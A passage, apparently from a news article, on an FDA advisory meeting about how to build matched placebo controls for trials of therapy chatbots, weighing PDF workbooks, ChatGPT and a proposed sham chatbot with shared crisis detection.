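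According to an FDA briefing paper for the meeting, the agency usually expects the control to match the device in everything except its therapeutic element, including how long people use it, because people in psychiatric trials respond strongly to placebos. The PDF workbook doesn't meet this standard, since people used it for a quarter as long. ChatGPT comes closer if participants follow the same schedule of sessions.

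A matched control is easy to make for a pill but difficult for a chatbot, because the conversation itself may be therapeutic. Pamela Scott, who works on psychiatric devices at the FDA, asked the committee what "an ideal sham arm" would be, according to the meeting transcript. Neither summary of the meeting specifies one. John Torous, a committee member, asked whether any symptom relief would differ from the effect of just chatting to a bot.

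One way to find out would be a trial whose control is a sham chatbot that takes turns, sounds kind and says only generic things. Participants might not notice the sham, since few of Woebot's users could tell its scripted version from its generative one. Both chatbots would need the same crisis detection, so that anyone in danger received more than generic sympathy. The trial would also need an untreated group, in case the sham made people worse, as the e-book may have done.
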